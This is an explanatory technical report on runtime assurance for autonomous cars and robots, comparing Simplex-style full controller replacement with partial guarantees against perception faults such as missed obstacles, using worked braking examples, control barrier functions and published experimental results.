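# Partial safety guarantees under perception faults versus full controller replacement in autonomous systems

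## Faults, guarantees and takeovers in an autonomous system

Autonomous cars and aircraft depend on software that engineers train on examples instead of writing rule by rule, and nobody can yet prove that such software will act safely in every situation. One response is runtime assurance, in which engineers leave the capable but unproven software in control and add a simpler component, small enough to verify, that checks it during operation and intervenes when needed. In the Simplex architecture, a verified backup controller takes over whenever the system nears danger. Perception Simplex, a later design for self-driving cars, guarantees safety only against one kind of perception fault, the failure to detect an obstacle, and otherwise leaves the main software in control.

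Papers in this field use many names for the same few parts, so this report uses the following terms. The *main controller* is the capable but unverified software that drives the vehicle. The *backup controller* is the simple, verified software that can take over, and the *monitor* is the verified component that triggers an intervention. The *safety layer* is all of the verifiable software, including any perception software of its own. An *override* is any safety layer command that changes or replaces the main controller's command.

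### From sensor to brakes

A car is driving towards a vehicle parked in its lane. A lidar on the car's roof sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to produce a cloud of points, each at a measured distance in a known direction. Cameras add images. Perception software turns these data into a list of objects (a vehicle, stationary, 40 metres ahead) and an estimate of where the lane runs. Planning software uses the list to compute a path and a speed, either around the parked vehicle or to a stop behind it. Control software converts the path into steering angle and brake pressure. The car moves, the sensors take new readings, and the cycle repeats.

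Within one cycle, information flows in one direction. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, model the software as a graph without loops in which every path ends at a single command to the vehicle, and each arrow can carry faults as well as data. Feedback occurs only through the physical world, because the car's motion changes what the sensors measure next. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) describes the same structure with four parts: sensor, perception network, controller and vehicle dynamics. In this arrangement, the planner works from the object list alone. If the parked vehicle is missing from the list, the planner computes a path that would be correct for an empty road.

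### Fault, error and failure

The standard vocabulary for describing how faults lead to failures comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the judged or supposed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it.

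Suppose the parked vehicle is a trailer standing sideways, and the perception software's training data included few such trailers. That gap is a dormant fault. When the trailer appears, the software computes too low a score for it (an error) and outputs a list of obstacles without it (a failure of perception). This failure is an external fault for the planner, which relies on the list. The planner then plots a path through the trailer, and the resulting collision is a failure of the whole car. The same event can therefore be a failure of one component and a fault for another. Papers on autonomous driving usually take the planner's perspective, so they call a missed obstacle a fault.

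Many errors never cause a failure. If the trailer stands behind a wall and the software detects the wall, missing the trailer does no harm, because a car that avoids the wall also avoids the trailer.

In the first kind of perception fault, the software detects an object but misjudges its distance, for example by placing the parked vehicle at 41 metres instead of 40. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) points out that the effect of such an error depends on its direction. Underestimating the distance makes the car brake early, which hurts only performance. Overestimating it is dangerous, but if engineers can bound the error, they can always assume the worst case. The paper's evaluation of a lidar-based detector on recorded driving data allowed an overestimate of 10 centimetres plus 5% of the true distance, which comes to 2.1 metres at 40 metres. A design that keeps an extra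 2.1 metres of clearance at that range is as safe as one with a perfect sensor, but slightly slower. Designers in control theory similarly assume that an unknown disturbance lies within a known set and prove safety for every disturbance in that set.

A *missed obstacle* is an obstacle that exists but is absent from the perception output (a false negative). A margin cannot help because there is no distance to correct. To cover this case, the controller would have to assume an obstacle at every spot on the road that appears empty, and the car would never move.

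Perception can also misplace lane boundaries, detect an obstacle that does not exist, or assign an object to the wrong class. Misclassification sometimes causes a missed obstacle, because many networks detect and classify objects in one computation. *Verifiable Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, from CPSIL, the University of Illinois lab behind Perception Simplex, makes this coupling a main complaint, because avoiding a collision requires knowing that an obstacle exists but not what type it is.

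A little crash evidence supports treating missed obstacles as a separate class of fault. Bansal and colleagues (2022) surveyed fatal collisions involving autonomous control and found four with public investigation reports. In three, the system failed to detect an obstacle: a truck, a crash attenuator (a roadside barrier that absorbs impact) and a white semi-trailer. In the fourth, the perception system ignored a pedestrian because its classification of her kept changing. These cases show that such faults occur in fatal crashes, but four are too few to estimate what share of crashes begins this way, and Bansal and colleagues caution that the system's response was not necessarily the cause.

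In a planning or control fault, the car may list the parked vehicle correctly but plan a path that clips its corner, or brake a second late. The car's own data already contains evidence of the danger, and a simple check of the command against the vehicle's listed position would expose it. The same check passes when perception misses the vehicle, because the list does not include it.

### Why learned perception resists verification

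Verifying software means proving that it meets a specification, but nobody has a specification for perception. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) observes that engineers use machine learning for perception precisely because they cannot write down the relation between input and correct output. *CAMUS* (2019) gives the example of a pedestrian: no exact description exists of what one looks like, least of all one that allows for weather, light and camera angle. Engineers want the software to detect everything that affects driving decisions and nothing else. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) notes that it is unclear how to state this in a formal language, so the training data serve as an implicit specification. A proof against that specification would not cover cases missing from the data, including the sideways trailer.

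Researchers can prove narrower properties of neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the annual contest between tools that do this. Each problem gives a tool one network, one precise property and a time limit for proving the property or finding a counterexample. A typical property is that no pixel change smaller than a threshold ε alters the label of a particular image, such as a handwritten digit. The tools have become strong, and the winner handles modern architectures such as transformers, but the organisers still call neural network verification an open problem. A proof about small changes to one image does not establish that the network will label the next trailer correctly. Bansal and colleagues (2026) add that such methods do not scale to the large networks in current driving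 software.

Testing cannot easily replace a safety guarantee. Jackson and colleagues cite an estimate that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is below the human rate of about one per 100 million miles. A large operator can eventually drive that far, but their second objection is harder to overcome. Any change to the code invalidates the statistics, and developers change driving software constantly. Aviation has an even stricter standard, under which engineers must show that a commercial aircraft stays safe under any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours.

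Proof takes a lot of work even where a specification exists. The verified operating-system kernel seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof took some 200,000 lines and 25 to 30 person-years. Any component that engineers intend to verify therefore needs to be small.

### Runtime assurance

With runtime assurance, engineers prove properties of the commands that reach the brakes instead of proving that the main controller is safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a filter between the main controller and the vehicle. The filter takes the system's current state and the main controller's proposed command, and outputs the command that the vehicle will execute. If the proposed command is safe, the filter passes it through unaltered. Otherwise the filter changes it as little as safety allows, or replaces it.

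The proof covers only the filter and assumes nothing about the main controller's internal workings. It therefore gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers do not have to repeat it after a software update, which answers the objection about changing code. Hobbs and colleagues still expect designers to have some independent confidence in the main controller.

In the leading example, the main controller is a human. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) computed that a crash was imminent, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

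The designers of that system ranked its requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. They put collision prevention last because pilots can switch the system off, which removes its protection. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so. A *needless override*, an intervention when no collision would have followed, therefore reduces safety as well as convenience.

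### What a guarantee consists of

A claim that a vehicle "is safe" means little unless it specifies the property that will hold, the faults that may occur without breaking it, and the conditions under which it holds. Avižienis and colleagues include the last two in their account of a dependability specification, which sets acceptable failures "for specified classes of faults and a given use environment". For the car and the parked vehicle, a guarantee might be that the car will not hit a stationary obstacle above a stated height, even if the main perception software omits that obstacle from its list, provided that the car stays below a stated speed, the brakes deliver a stated deceleration and the air is clear enough for the lidar. The guarantee needs a minimum height because no sensor could detect every obstacle, however low, and a maximum speed because no brakes could stop the car in time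 at every speed.

A *fault class* is a defined kind of fault, such as missed obstacles or wrong lane boundaries. A *partial guarantee* is a proof of safety that holds only for named fault classes and under stated conditions. Every guarantee has conditions, but this one is partial because it covers only a few fault classes. A general runtime-assurance filter tolerates any fault in the main controller, but only if the state it receives is accurate or wrong within known bounds, which is a large implicit assumption about perception.

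The conditions of a safety proof deserve as much scrutiny as the property it proves, because the proof guarantees nothing once they fail. Some researchers write "safety contracts" for learned components, which, as *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) explains, give certain guarantees if a defined set of assumptions holds. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* points out that when a component breaks its contract, this approach does not quantify how unsafe the system has become. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that perception errors, or surroundings unlike the training data, can undermine the assumptions behind a safety argument before any visible violation. A safety layer should therefore check its own conditions where it can. Auto GCAS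 does this, and its requirements forbid a recovery manoeuvre when a supporting subsystem has failed.

### Two questions that separate the designs

Runtime assurance designs differ in which faults their guarantees cover and in how much control the safety layer takes over when it acts.

Filters vary in how much control they take. A filter can substitute the safe command closest to the one proposed, so that a driver or passenger barely notices. It can also cap the speed or hand all control to the backup controller. *Full replacement* means handing over all control during operation, whatever fault caused the danger. It does not mean building a vehicle without learned software. Some systems return control as soon as the danger has passed, while others wait for a release condition, such as a reset by a human supervisor.

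Designers have to decide separately which faults a safety layer covers and how far it overrides the main controller. The Perception Simplex paper sets out to give specific guarantees "rather than complete replacement", but when its safety layer finds a missed obstacle on a collision course, it applies the emergency brake, and the car abandons its trip until the fault clears. During that stop, the main controller loses as much authority as it would in any takeover. When no such fault is present, the main controller keeps its full function, subject to a speed limit. A filter that makes the smallest safe correction can cover every fault in the main controller while changing its commands only slightly.

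When a safety layer uses software simple enough to verify, that software has to be more cautious the more faults it handles, so it will more often slow or stop a vehicle that was in no danger. Limiting the layer to fewer faults preserves more of the main controller's ability, but makes the vehicle's safety depend more on unverified software.

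## Replacing the main controller: the Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture guarantees safety no matter what goes wrong in the main controller's software, and it always responds by fully replacing that controller.

### Origins in factory upgrades

Engineers designed Simplex in the 1990s so that they could change an industrial plant's software while the plant was running. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a factory whose researchers had improved a production process that required only small software changes. The line manager refused to introduce it because the last attempt to change that code had halted production and cost thousands of dollars. Running copies of the program on three computers and taking a majority vote does not make such upgrades safe, because two old copies will outvote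 a single upgraded one, while two upgraded copies with the same bug will outvote the remaining old one.

Simplex instead runs a new controller beside an old, trusted one, while a monitor tracks the physical system itself. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this with a personal computer that balanced an upright pendulum. They invited audiences to rewrite the control software while it ran, even if their changes contained bugs, and report that these changes could improve the balancing but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies the design to a machine that deposits thin films during semiconductor manufacture.

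*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They give the fast program a time limit and let it rearrange the list, but not add, delete or alter items. They then check in a single pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list, so the combination always sorts correctly, however bad the fast program is.

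Control software is harder to check, because there may be no way to establish that a steering command is correct. Sha's solution is to let a vehicle execute a command of unknown quality as long as the backup controller could still recover from the resulting state. His practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. Under the sophisticated controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the simpler one can handle.

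### The recoverable region

The *recoverable region* is the set of states from which engineers have proved that the backup controller will keep the system safe. For a car, a state might consist of its position and speed. The region excludes some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car traveling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall has not crashed, but it cannot stop in time.

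Foo's seminar presentation *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, on Sha's 2001 paper of the same name, summarises a method for computing such a region. Engineers write down the plant's limits, such as a maximum engine speed. Each limit is a flat boundary in the space of possible states, and together they enclose a many-sided shape. Switching at the edge of that shape would be too late, so engineers look inside it for an ellipsoid that the state won't leave once the backup controller takes over and starts bringing it back to the target. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target that shrinks under the backup controller. Standard optimisation software can find the largest such ellipsoid. Some chemical processes have no precise model, so engineers may have to find the region by experiment, which provides evidence that it is safe but doesn't prove it.

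### The safety argument

The monitor runs at fixed intervals, and the proof of safety is an induction over these cycles. It needs three facts:

1. The system starts inside the recoverable region.
2. The monitor passes a command from the main controller only if the system will stay safe throughout the coming cycle and end it inside the region.
3. From any state inside the region, the backup controller keeps the system safe and inside the region for another cycle.

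Suppose the system is inside the region when a cycle begins. If the main controller's command passes the check, the system will still be inside when the cycle ends. If it fails the check, the backup controller takes over and keeps the system inside. Either way, the next cycle also begins inside the region. Since the first cycle begins there, every cycle does, and the system never becomes unsafe.

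None of the three facts depends on how the main controller computes its commands, which could even come from a random number generator. The monitor treats a missing command as a failed one. Sha and colleagues therefore state as a theorem that a version of Simplex running on three computers tolerates an unlimited number of errors in the main controller's software.

### A car approaching a parked vehicle

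Suppose a car is driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a vehicle parked in its lane. The car can brake at 7.5 m/s² and accelerate at 3 m/s², and the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds. The backup controller always brakes as hard as it can. At speed v, the car needs v²/(2 × 7.5) metres to stop, which is 15 metres at 15 m/s. The recoverable region therefore contains every combination of gap and speed in which the gap is at least v²/15 metres.

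The monitor must switch to the backup controller before the gap shrinks to 15 metres, because the car could leave the region between two checks. In the worst case, the main controller accelerates as hard as possible for the whole cycle. The car then covers 15 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 1.515 metres and reaches 15.3 m/s, from which it needs 15.3²/15 = 15.606 metres to stop. The total is 17.12 metres, so the backup controller must take over before the gap falls below about 17.1 metres.

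At a gap of 17.2 metres, the main controller can keep control for another cycle, because even if it accelerates fully, the backup controller can still stop the car 8 centimetres short of the parked vehicle. At 17.0 metres, another cycle of full acceleration would lead to a collision at about 1.3 m/s, even if the backup controller braked immediately afterwards.

Because the backup controller can only brake, the monitor intervenes even if the main controller was about to steer around the parked vehicle, which makes the override needless. Foo's summary of the 2001 paper is more optimistic, claiming that the simple controller generally has the larger stable region and so will not restrict the sophisticated one. This is plausible for a pendulum, which both controllers try to keep upright, but less plausible on a road, where drivers routinely steer past objects when they are already too close to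 stop.

### What the argument assumes

The proof depends on an accurate state estimate, an accurate model of the vehicle, working actuators and reliable timing.

The monitor needs the gap and the speed as inputs. Sha and colleagues explicitly assume that the plant's state is observable, which is reasonable for a pendulum with an angle sensor on its axle. A safety margin can compensate for a bounded error in the measured gap or speed, but not for a missed obstacle.

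Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid if the real system deviates significantly from the model. Suppose rain has reduced the car's braking to 5 m/s² but the monitor still uses 7.5 m/s². If the main controller accelerates for one last cycle from a gap of 17.12 metres, the car will hit the parked vehicle at 8.8 m/s despite full braking.

The backup controller also needs working hardware, such as brakes. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out that a physical failure can change a system's dynamics so much that the original Simplex design no longer works. They propose a version that addresses software and physical failures together.

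Finally, the monitor and backup controller must run on schedule. Sha and colleagues use a scheduling theory that guarantees every task will meet its deadline if the processor's total load stays below a threshold. But a faulty main controller could use more processor time than planned. One of their remedies is to give the safety software higher priority, so that the main controller cannot delay it for long.

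Designers can allow for a known limitation by switching to the backup controller earlier. The table shows how far from the parked vehicle the switch would have to happen at 15 m/s if one condition in the example changed.

| Condition | Gap at takeover |
|---|---|
| Original example | 17.1 m |
| Sensors may overestimate the gap by 10 cm plus 5% | 18.1 m, as measured |
| Brakes take 0.2 s to respond | 20.2 m |
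| Brakes deliver only 5 m/s² | 24.9 m |
| Monitor runs every 0.5 s | 26.0 m |

Each allowance makes the car brake for more obstacles that the main controller would have avoided.

### Faults in the computer itself

The induction also requires that a fault in the main controller cannot corrupt the monitor or the backup controller. If all three run under one operating system, a crash of that system can stop them all. In the three-computer version from 1995, one computer controls the plant while the others monitor it. If the controlling computer violates the safety requirements, the others replace it within two sampling periods of when the violation becomes detectable. This protects the plant even against malicious software, as long as it is confined to one computer.

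System-Level Simplex puts the monitor and backup controller on dedicated hardware. Sha describes generating a circuit design from a verified specification and loading it onto an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can configure. The safety layer then runs without an operating system, so operating-system faults cannot affect it. *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* (Bak, 2009) presents this combined hardware and software design for industrial use. The same safety argument now covers faults in both the main controller's code and the platform that runs it.

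### Less cautious switching tests

A recoverable region computed in advance is usually smaller than it could be. An ellipsoid is easy to check, but it leaves out many states from which the backup controller could recover. The car's 17.1-metre rule is also cautious, because it assumes full acceleration whatever the main controller has requested. If the main controller is already braking at 2 m/s², the car needs only 16.1 metres, so the monitor could intervene a metre later.

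Real-time reachability uses this slack. During operation, the monitor computes the set of states the vehicle could reach in the near future, given its current state, the proposed command and bounds on the uncertainties. If this set touches an obstacle, the backup controller takes over. The exact set can rarely be computed, so the algorithm computes a larger set guaranteed to contain it. This may cause false alarms, but the monitor cannot miss a collision that its model allows.

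Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, built such a monitor for one-tenth-scale model racing cars. The control cycle ran 20 times a second, and in each cycle the monitor had 25 milliseconds to compute where the car could go in the next 1.0 second. They chose 1.0 second after measuring how long the car took to stop at speeds below 1.5 m/s. The algorithm first divides that second into ten equal steps and computes a box for each, containing every state possible during that step. If time remains, it halves the step length and starts again, which doubles the number of boxes and makes them fit the possible states more tightly. Before each pass, it estimates whether the pass will finish in time, because an incomplete pass can't prove that the car is safe.

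Musau and colleagues tested three main controllers on cars in simulation: one followed the centre line of the track, one steered towards the widest gap, and one was a neural network that steered from camera images. They first let the controllers drive without a backup and recorded the share of commands that the monitor would have accepted as safe. Higher speeds and more obstacles generally lowered this share. At speeds above 0.5 m/s, the neural network often crashed even on a track without obstacles. The gap-seeking controller had a relatively low share of safe commands but the fewest collisions of the three.

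Musau and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the gap-seeking controller's tendency to steer close to walls and other cars. The test probably contributes too, because it assumes that the car will hold its current steering angle for a full second, but the controller can correct the angle after a twentieth of a second. Many of the rejected commands would therefore have led to needless overrides.

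The study's Simplex backup controller was based on the same gap-seeking method and was not formally verified. The monitor can give a sound warning of a collision within its model, but the induction also requires proof that the backup controller will avoid the collision. The software also ran on ordinary Linux, where it occasionally missed deadlines. The study shows that cheap onboard computers can run the switching test, but it does not establish a complete Simplex guarantee.

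### Checking an unverified backup controller

It is feasible to prove that a backup controller is safe from every state in a region if the controller only brakes, but much harder if it also steers. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) presents Black-Box Simplex, a design that replaces this advance proof with checks during operation.

In each cycle, the backup controller supplies a plan to follow the main controller's next command. The monitor simulates the command followed by the plan. It accepts the command only if the whole sequence is safe and ends in a state where the vehicle can safely remain, such as standing still away from traffic. If it accepts the command, it stores the plan, and the vehicle carries out that plan if the check fails in the next cycle. The induction works as before, except that each cycle begins with a stored, checked plan instead of a state inside a precomputed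 region.

With this design, the backup controller could swerve around the parked vehicle, even if a neural network computed the swerve. A backup controller that plans poorly does not make the car unsafe, because its poor plans fail the check and the car just falls back on an earlier plan more often. However, the monitor has to simulate a complete escape within every cycle, and the simulation still requires an accurate state and model.

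### Giving control back

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes traditional Simplex as leaving the backup controller in control once it has taken over. This suits a factory, where engineers can repair a faulty upgrade before trying it again. A car that meets several hazards on one journey needs a rule for returning control to the main controller.

Using the same threshold to switch to the backup controller and back again works badly. Suppose the backup controller takes over at 17.12 metres and brakes for one cycle. The car is slightly slower, so it passes the test again and returns to the main controller. If the main controller accelerates, the car fails the test a tenth of a second later. The car remains safe in this simple example but jerks between braking and accelerating. In systems with more complicated dynamics, alternating between two controllers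 can itself cause instability.

SOTER, a 2019 programming framework for robots, avoids this by defining a second, stricter set of states. The main controller regains control only when the robot reaches a state from which any commands over two monitor periods would leave it safe. Programmers must also show that the backup controller eventually brings the robot into such a state. Under the two-period rule, the car's backup controller would brake for about one second, until the speed had fallen from 15 to about 7.3 m/s. The model racing cars instead used a timer, which returned control to the main controller after its commands had passed the check for 30 consecutive cycles, or 1.5 seconds.

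Neural Simplex also returns control, but it first retrains the neural network that issued the unsafe command, while the backup controller is in charge. Phan and colleagues tested the design on controllers for a rover in an obstacle field and for an artificial pancreas. Safety does not depend on whether the retraining succeeds, because the monitor keeps checking every command. Successful retraining reduces the number of future takeovers.

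### A pendulum and a rover

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes two working systems with neural networks as main controllers. In both, one circuit board runs two virtual machines, one for the neural network and one for the monitor and backup controller. A hypervisor, a small program beneath both operating systems, isolates the two virtual machines from each other. This gives some of the protection of System-Level Simplex without a second computer.

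Their first system balances a pendulum on the end of a rotating arm. Its state x consists of the two angles and their rates of change, and a matrix P describes the ellipsoid of states from which the backup controller can recover. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor computes xᵀPx, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The backup controller takes over if this value reaches 1 and returns control once the value falls below 0.1. When the experimenters pushed the pendulum hard, the neural network drove it towards instability, and the backup controller restored its balance.

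The monitor also switches if the neural network misses a deadline. Control commands are due every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.98 milliseconds.

This implementation omits one step of the proof. The induction requires the monitor to predict the next state, but the monitor checks only the present one, so a bad command could in principle push the pendulum beyond recovery between checks. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this and say they skipped the prediction to save computing time. They note that the true recoverable region extends well beyond the ellipsoid and that the problem never arose in their experiments. They also simulated recovery from sampled points along the ellipsoid's edge while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and recovery succeeded from every point. These are good reasons to expect the pendulum to stay up, but they are not an absolute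 guarantee, as Nesti and colleagues say of the sampling.

The second system is a small rover that drives along a corridor to a printed code at the far end. Its safety layer uses only lidar, because Nesti and colleagues consider camera-based distances less reliable and hard to assure. Ten times a second, the layer discards all lidar points higher than the rover and reduces the rest to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side. These distances determine which of three zones the rover is in. The safety layer limits the speed to 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle zone. In the inner zone it stops the rover, and a human operator has to acknowledge the stop before the neural network can drive again.

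Nesti and colleagues ran three main tests of the safety layer:

- They drove the rover at a wall at its top speed of about 3 m/s, and it stopped without a collision.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the safety layer ordered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle of detecting the box.
- They simulated a cyberattack that doubled the neural network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s. The safety layer capped the speed in the bends and on parts of the straight, and the rover completed the course without an emergency stop.

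The rover has no proven recoverable region. Nesti and colleagues set the zones and speed limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the smooth floor. They also made the side zones smaller than a cautious design would require, since larger ones would have stopped the rover constantly in a corridor two metres wide. They argue that this is safe enough because the neural network normally drives at no more than 1 m/s. That argument depends on the main controller behaving normally, but a full Simplex guarantee is supposed to hold even when it doesn't.

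### Correcting commands instead of switching

In the two outer zones, the rover's safety layer leaves the neural network in control and only limits the rover's speed. Safety filters generalise this approach by making the smallest correction that keeps the system safe.

Suppose the car is 17.0 metres from the parked vehicle at 15 m/s and the main controller requests full acceleration at 3 m/s². Simplex would brake at 7.5 m/s². The car could accelerate at 2.4 m/s² for one more cycle and still be able to stop, so a filter would reduce the command by only 0.6 m/s². In the next cycle, however, the car would have no distance to spare and the filter would have to brake as hard as Simplex, so choosing the smallest correction in each cycle delays the intervention without making it gentler.

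Control barrier functions solve this problem by limiting how quickly a system may approach the edge of its safe region. For the car, engineers could define the safety margin as the gap minus the stopping distance, and allow it to shrink by at most 10% per cycle. At a gap of 30 metres the margin is 15 metres, and one cycle at constant speed reduces it to 13.5 metres, the full 10% allowed. The filter therefore lets the car hold its speed but not accelerate. As the gap closes, the filter requires gradually harder braking. Hobbs and colleagues cite such smooth, minimal corrections as one reason runtime assurance is becoming more popular.

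This filter responds more gently than Simplex, but it starts to restrict full acceleration at 36 metres, about twice the distance at which Simplex would switch. It also has to find the closest safe command within every cycle, and it relies on the same accurate state, vehicle model, brakes and timing as Simplex.

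## Why replacement fails when the vehicle misperceives the world

The Simplex proof concerns the vehicle's true state, such as its real speed and distance from the parked vehicle. The monitor has only an estimate of that state, which software computes from sensor data. The proof therefore holds only if the true state would pass the monitor's test whenever the estimate does.

### A wrong distance and a missing obstacle

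For the car at 15 m/s, the backup controller has to take over before the gap falls below 17.12 metres. If the measured gap can be wrong by up to 1 metre, engineers can raise the threshold to a measured gap of 18.12 metres. The true gap is then at least 17.12 metres, so the proof still works. But if the sensor reads a metre short, the backup controller takes over at a true gap of 19.12 metres, and the car brakes two metres sooner than necessary. If the car might also be going 0.5 m/s faster than measured, the threshold rises by another 1.1 metres.

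Now suppose perception omits the parked vehicle, and the next object on its list is a wall 200 metres away. The monitor computes a gap of 200 metres when the true gap is 17. A margin of about 183 metres would correct this, but the car would then brake for anything within 200 metres. If the list is empty, there is no measured gap to correct, so no finite margin helps. The monitor keeps accepting commands as the car leaves the recoverable region, and never triggers the backup controller, which could have stopped the car in time.

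Even a brief miss can cause a crash. If the parked vehicle drops off the list at a gap of 17.2 metres and returns 0.4 seconds later, the car has moved 6 metres closer and will hit it at about 7.5 m/s even under full braking. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) measured this effect in highway following. When the vehicle ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The controller treated the returning vehicle as a new detection and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average.

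*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examined four learned planners on nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city drives. Objects that the planner had detected accounted for 71% to 85% of collisions, and objects it had not detected accounted for 10.6% to 20.7%. A monitor that checks plans against the planner's own object list could therefore address most of these collisions, but it would miss those with undetected objects.

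### One perception system behind both controllers

If the monitor reads the same object list as the main controller, one perception fault disables both. In the software graph that Bansal and colleagues (2026) use, faults also spread along such dependencies to safety functions.

A backup controller that steers still needs the object list after it takes over, unlike one that only brakes. Suppose the monitor correctly hands over control because the main controller is about to hit a car on the list. The backup controller then swerves into the next lane, where perception has missed a motorcycle. Full replacement has put a verified controller in charge, but that controller uses the same wrong list as the unverified one it replaced.

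Running several copies of the perception software does not help, because every copy will miss the same sideways trailer. Two different detectors do better, but only to the extent that their faults are independent. Suppose each misses one obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both detectors will miss the same obstacle about one time in a million. If a tenth of each detector's misses share a cause with the other's, such as a type of trailer missing from both training sets, both will miss about one obstacle in 10,000.

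### Adding an error term to a barrier function

Where the error does have a known bound, engineers can build it into the safety filter. With the control barrier functions described earlier, where h(x) is the safety margin in state x, the filter allows a command u only if

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes under the command, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 that limits how fast the margin can shrink. When the margin reaches zero, it cannot shrink further, so the system cannot become unsafe.

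For the car at gap d, speed v and acceleration u, h = d − v²/15 and ḣ = −v − (2v/15)u. Choosing α(h) = h gives the earlier limit of about 10% per cycle. At a gap of 30 metres and a speed of 15 m/s, the car may then hold its speed but not accelerate.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, replace the true state with the estimate x̂ and subtract an error term:

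ḣ(x̂, u) − (a + b‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂)).

Both a and b are proportional to ε, the largest possible error in the estimate, and depend on how steeply the terms of the condition change with the state. The term b‖u‖ grows with the size of the command because a strong command chosen for the wrong state can do harm. If the car measures its speed exactly and its gap to within 1 metre, then a is 1 and b is 0. At a measured gap of 30 metres, the condition becomes −15 − 2u − 1 ≥ −15, so the car must brake at at least 0.5 m/s². It may hold its speed only at 31 metres or more, 1 metre further than if the gap were measured exactly.

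The bound ε is hard to determine because it has to hold in every state the vehicle may enter, whereas machine-learning research, as Dean and colleagues note, usually analyses average error. A large ε can also leave no command that satisfies the condition. Engineers often respond by allowing small violations at a high penalty, which keeps the filter running but gives up the strict guarantee.

Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, using a model trained on 800 labelled examples to estimate its position and tilt from camera images. With the assumed error bound ε set to 0.2, the robust filter kept the Segway inside its safe set, while a standard filter did not. The Segway stayed safe even though the largest error in the robust filter's run was 0.201, slightly over the bound. The example shows how easily a learned estimate can violate a theorem's assumptions.

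The theorem also assumes that the sensor data determine the state uniquely, which is false when an obstacle is hidden behind a lorry. If an obstacle is visible to the sensor but missing from the perception output, the error bound fails instead.

### What recent filters achieve

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compared several ways of accounting for state estimation error. Some filters evaluate the safety condition at the single estimate and subtract a margin, as Dean and colleagues do. These tend to allow collisions as errors grow. Others look for one command that is safe in every state the vehicle might be in. These can make the vehicle slow or stop, because if the obstacle might be slightly to the left or slightly to the right, no single steering direction suits both cases.

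Rober and colleagues propose a compromise, the DMR-CBF. It takes the worst case over all possible states for the part of the condition that does not depend on the command, but uses only the state estimate for the part that does. After choosing a command, the filter can run a further check, and a command that passes is provably safe. In a second version, the NMR-CBF, a neural network supplies the margin, which makes the filter faster and less cautious but leaves it without a formal guarantee.

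Each filter was tested in 1,000 simulated runs of a quadrotor flying past an obstacle. The table gives the results at an error level of 0.30.

| Filter | Unsafe runs | Runs that timed out | Mean time to goal | Computation per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 0% | 4.33 s | 0.01 ms |
| Standard barrier function | 17.7% | 0% | 4.50 s | 0.47 ms |
| Estimate plus self-adjusting margin (R-CBF-QP) | 15.7% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.54 ms |
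| One command safe in all possible states (Duality CBF) | 0% | 2.0% | 4.68 s | 45.28 ms |
| DMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 4.58 s | 2.27 ms |
| NMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 4.56 s | 0.57 ms |

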